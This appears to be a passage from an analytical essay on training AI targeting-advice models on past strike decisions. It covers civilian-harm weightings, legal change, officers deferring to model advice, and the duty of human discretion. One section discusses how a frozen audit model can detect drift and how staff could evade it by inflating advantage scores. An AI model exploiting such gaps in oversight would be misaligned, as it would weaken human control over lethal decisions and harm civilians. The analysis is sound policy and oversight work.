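A new cutoff can change the labels even if every commander keeps the same k. For example, a commander with a k of 2 would approve a strike on a moving target with an advantage of 6 and two expected deaths, since 6 is more than 2 × 2. But under a cutoff of zero, the request has to go to a higher level, and Adams notes that an answer can take days when operators have only minutes. The target drives away, and the file shows a proposed strike that was never carried out. Headquarters then raises the cutoff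 to five, and the commander approves the next strike of this kind at once. A program that treats the first file as a refusal will infer that k was above 3 and has since fallen to 3 or less.

Rising casualties don't prove that commanders have changed their weighting either. The Cipher Brief's *After Israel’s Retaliation Against Iran, What Comes Next?* describes a partly declassified US review of the campaign against ISIS. The review found temporary increases in confirmed civilian casualties between January 2015 and December 2017, but concluded that delegating the authority to strike was not a major cause. Those years include the battle for Mosul, where a commander with an unchanged k could have accepted more deaths because the targets mattered more.

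### Changes that leave the weighting alone

Lawyers disagree about how much long-term harm to services should count when weighing a strike. If the accepted answer changes, the number of deaths counted changes, but k may not. For example, a strike on a pumping station has an advantage of 6, and k is 2. The blast will kill one person, and dirty water will probably kill three more over the following months. A commander who counts only the blast compares 6 with 2 and approves, while one who counts all four deaths compares 6 with 8 and refuses. If the accepted view shifts to counting all four, an old approval becomes a bad example to learn from, even though it may have been defensible when it was made.

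If the program has an explicit k, its designers can keep that weighting and add the missing water deaths to the estimate. This works if the commanders in the files ignored those deaths. If they took them into account and refused such strikes, but the files listed only the one death from the blast, the program will have inferred a k above 6, and adding the water deaths would count them twice. A program that copies verdicts has no separate death count to correct, so people would have to reread and relabel the old files.

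Other legal changes don't fit the formula at all. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a presentation to UN experts, Lieblich (2016) pointed to a 2006 Israeli Supreme Court ruling and 2009 ICRC guidance that both support a duty to arrest civilians who take part in fighting, where possible, instead of killing them. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) note in *Programmed to Obey* that important states and commentators largely rejected the ICRC's guidance. An army that accepts this duty must refuse some strikes whatever the value of k, while an ally that rejects it may approve them, so the two couldn't use the same past approvals as examples of lawful strikes.

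A new kind of war can change the military value of a target. A rocket launcher might score 4 in a long campaign against insurgents and 8 in the first week of an invasion, when its rockets are hitting the port where reinforcements land. With two expected deaths and a k of 3, the expected harm counts as 6, so the right answer changes from refusal to approval. If staff keep using the old scores, the program will refuse a strike that its own weighting supports. Human Rights Watch similarly says that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system that will operate in another.

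### Two periods in one archive

Sometimes the weighting changes. In an invented archive, commanders weight each expected death at k = 3 for several years, and their successors use k = 1. A proposed strike has an advantage of 4 and two expected deaths. The earlier commanders refuse it because 4 is less than 3 × 2, while their successors approve it because 4 is more than 1 × 2.

A model trained on equal numbers of files from both periods gives a 50 per cent chance of approval. Neither group had any doubt about the case, but an officer would naturally take that figure to mean it was a close one. Here the figure results from a change of policy, but it could also result from an even split among reviewers considering the same question under the same policy. An officer can't tell from the number alone which of the two has happened.

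The toy model from the garage example would fit these files with a k of 2, a value nobody ever used. It would then approve a strike with an advantage of 5 and two expected deaths, as the later commanders would, and refuse one with an advantage of 3 and two expected deaths, as the earlier ones would. No commander, lawyer or minister has agreed to this apparent compromise.

The balance between the periods also depends on how many files each produced. If the strict years produced 100 such files and the loose years 900, the model's estimate of the chance of approval is 90 per cent. Looser rules and heavier fighting both tend to produce more approved strikes, so an archive pooled without correction will give more weight to the periods when commanders accepted the most harm.

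Adding the date to each file solves part of the problem. The model's output can then show that commanders always refused this strike before the change and always approved it afterwards. Somebody still has to specify which of the two policies applies to tomorrow's strike. If k fell gradually from 3 to 1 over several years, no clear date would divide the files. Designers often give recent examples more weight then, which keeps forecasts accurate but also makes the model follow the change in k.

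### When advice becomes training data

A model that advises commanders changes the records it will later be trained on. For example, commanders working without the model might approve 60 of 100 similar strike proposals and refuse 40. A model trained on such records would predict approval, the more common decision, and recommend it every time. If commanders follow that advice in half of the 40 cases they would have refused, the new records will contain 80 approvals.

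The program's advice now matches 80 per cent of commanders' decisions, up from 60. Headquarters announces the improvement, and commanders trust the program more. The next year they follow its advice in three-quarters of the cases where they would otherwise have rejected it, and agreement reaches 90 per cent. Agreement rises because commanders read the advice before they decide, which does not make the strikes any more lawful.

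The loop depends on officers deferring to the program, and Human Rights Watch warns that people tend to defer to a system even when its output is wrong. Strike results can't expose bad advice the way unpaid debts eventually would in lending, so headquarters may see no performance figure except rising agreement between officers and the program.

Armed forces could interrupt the loop with little effort. Commanders could log their own verdict before seeing the program's, and developers could train only on those first verdicts. A random tenth of proposals could also go to commanders without advice. In the example, commanders would refuse about four in ten of these, compared with one in ten of the rest, and the gap would measure the program's influence. This check would weaken over time, because even officers deciding alone would come to know what the program usually recommends.

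### Whether the decisions could shape the law

Customary law develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. A strike recommended by software is still the act of a state, so thousands of machine-advised approvals might seem to count as practice. If they did, a model could learn a weighting of civilian harm from past decisions, spread it to new ones, and help create the law by which those decisions are judged.

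This would probably not happen directly. An officer who approves a strike because the screen shows 90 per cent may have formed no view of the law, and officers often refuse strikes because of policy rather than law. Most of the files are also secret, so other states cannot accept or reject the practice they record. The approvals would carry more weight if a government publicly defended them as lawful and other governments accepted that position.

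Shared procedures are a more likely route. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* starts from the observation that software needs numerical values for terms the law leaves unquantified. A state might decide, for example, that 80 per cent certainty about a target is enough to remove legal doubt, or that a precaution with less than a 20 per cent chance of success isn't feasible. Commanders would probably apply the same definitions when working without AI, since one set is simpler than two. Allies would exchange definitions, and some could become common standards. Governments might resist, because vague rules leave them more freedom.

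This argument is most convincing for software whose designers write its parameters down, such as the chapter's example of a computer model of proportionality in which numbers represent the relative importance of civilian life, ground gained and other values. A network can be trained on strike files without anyone writing down how much each value matters. An alliance could install it at every headquarters without any government having decided what "excessive" means. Practice would become more uniform, but the law would stay as vague as before. A definite standard may also be a bad one. If allies agreed on a k of 1, they would have fewer arguments, but civilians might be worse off than when half the allies used 3.

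### A duty to decide afresh

On one view of the law, a fixed weighting is unacceptable in a weapon however many states agree on it. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because nobody exercises proper discretion when they are used. The argument has four premises:

1. Modern war is largely an exercise of executive power by a state over individuals.
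2. Officials who hold such power must consider each case individually and may not bind themselves in advance.
3. In an attack, this duty continues until the last moment before firing.
4. An autonomous weapon follows algorithms fixed beforehand, so it can't consider the case afresh.

Therefore, humans must make the final targeting decision when human lives are affected.

The claim about executive power is about how war has changed. Lieblich's presentation contrasts today's wars with war under the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules of 1863, which classed enemy citizens as part of the enemy and subject to the hardships of war. Most wars now are between a state and an armed group, often in a failing state where no accountable government protects civilians and the attacker decides their fate. This description fits a drone campaign against militants much better than a war between two national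 armies. Lieblich replies that even in a war between armies, the usual moral justification for attacking soldiers is that they pose a threat, so someone must check whether a particular soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

Lieblich admits that the law of armed conflict doesn't refer directly to administrative law, the law that governs officials' decisions, but connects the two through the duty in Article 57 to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Lieblich interprets this as a duty to exercise continuous discretion. One reason for the duty is respect for the person affected by the decision. The other is that nobody can foresee complicated situations well enough to settle them in advance, so officials have to keep adjusting. This second reason applies directly to a learned weighting, which was settled before anyone knew about the next war. It applies even if, as a critic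 could argue, a weapon satisfies the duty of constant care by reliably sparing civilians.

The requirement to keep deciding until the last moment seems to rule out artillery too, because nobody can recall a shell after it is fired. Lieblich answers that circumstances rarely change in the short time before a shell lands, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate alone for long periods. Landmines also stay active for a long time, and Lieblich suggests this may be part of what is wrong with them.

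Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, raises the harder objection that soldiers often don't weigh each attack afresh either, because they are following orders. Drawing on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Bassok argues that orders exist to spare soldiers from weighing the reasons again. Soldiers have to disobey only manifestly unlawful orders, and recognising these doesn't require the kind of review that administrative law demands. For Bassok, soldiers differ from autonomous weapons because they have emotions, and may recoil from an order that lawyers have cleared. Lieblich and Benvenisti could respond that the commander who gave the order still had to exercise discretion, but that would place the duty on the commander rather than on the person who fires.

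Lieblich considers several ways a weapon might satisfy the duty. Its programmers exercised discretion, but before the attack, when they couldn't know its circumstances. The commander who deploys the weapon also exercises discretion, but probably can't predict what it will do. If the commander could predict this exactly, Lieblich argues, the weapon would be too simple to apply the law. Designers might instead program it to stop in situations too complex for it, but recognising such a situation already takes discretion.

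Technical progress most affects the premise about fixed algorithms. Lieblich limits it to machines without human-like metacognition, the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. Current language models can review their own answers and respond to facts that no programmer listed, so they are much less rigid than the systems people had in mind in 2016. Whether this amounts to discretion in the legal sense is an open question. A program that applies a stored k to two scores clearly doesn't exercise any. If the program only advises, a commander can still meet the duty, but only by reconsidering the strike rather than just accepting the recommendation.

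Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons on a different ground. Because the law never requires an attack, a soldier is always free to hold fire. They retell George Orwell's story of not shooting at an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. They fear that weapons programmed with the legal rules would use all the force the law allows, against every legitimate target.

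A model trained on real decisions might avoid this, because it could learn from cases where commanders refused strikes that the law allowed. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They add that the restraint would still be pre-programmed, and that a machine copying human behaviour might also copy excessive force driven by fear or revenge. The model could also learn restraint only from the decisions that the archive recorded.

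### The case for a fixed standard

Newer decisions can be worse than older ones, because after a massacre or months of heavy losses, commanders may give enemy civilians' lives less and less weight. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and feels no anger. Decades of psychological research show that no such person exists, and Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than human soldiers. There is no agreed standard for measuring that improvement in proportionality judgments, but a model trained before a war at least won't be affected by anger that builds up during it.

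Models are also easy to change. If a court ruled that deaths from dirty water count, an engineer could add them to the formula within days, while officers might keep their old habits for years. But the model would have no decisions under the new ruling to learn from, so lawyers would have to specify the change themselves. The model could start learning again only after commanders had decided enough close cases under the ruling.

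Auditing decisions against an old model could also help detect drift. For example, headquarters could freeze a model with a k of 3 before the war and never use it to approve or refuse strikes. Each month, an inspector would count how many approved strikes the model would have refused. If the number rose from five in a hundred to thirty, the inspector would read the files on those strikes. Commanders may have loosened their standard, but a change in the law or a sudden increase in what was at stake may explain the rise better. Human Rights Watch has called for states to set out how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection when they use AI, and this audit would be part of an answer.

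The alarm works only if the model stays frozen. Suppose k falls by 0.2 a month, from 3 to 1 over ten months. A model retrained every month would differ from current practice by only 0.2 each time, which few strikes would reveal. After ten months, a frozen model would differ by the full 2. An armed force that also wants up-to-date forecasts would therefore need a second copy that is retrained.

Staff could also hide the drift, even without meaning to, by raising the advantage scores. With a k of 3 and two expected deaths, a strike with an advantage of 4 sets off the alarm, but one with an advantage of 6 doesn't. If staff under pressure start scoring ordinary targets at 6, the alarm won't go off even though commanders are approving the same strikes. The inspector would also have to watch how the scores for similar targets change over time, allowing for real changes in the targets' importance.

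### Who chooses the years

In the two-period example, if a headquarters trains the program on the strict years, the program requires an advantage of 6 for two expected deaths. If it trains on the loose years, the program requires only 2. Whoever chooses the training years therefore also chooses the weight given to civilian harm, though this may look like a routine decision about data.

The most recent years reflect current law and weapons, but they also include any recent loosening of practice. The strictest years would protect civilians best, but commanders may have refused strikes then because of a policy stricter than the law, so a program trained on those years couldn't reliably show where the legal limit lies. A headquarters could instead use years that independent lawyers have reviewed and found acceptable, if there are any. The lawyers would then supply the standard, and the files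 would show how commanders applied it.

An armed force could require a minister or senior commander to approve, on legal advice, which years of strike decisions are used, and to state which policies applied in those years. Without such a rule, a contractor may make the choice and use only the files from 2019 onwards because the older ones are on a network the company can't access.
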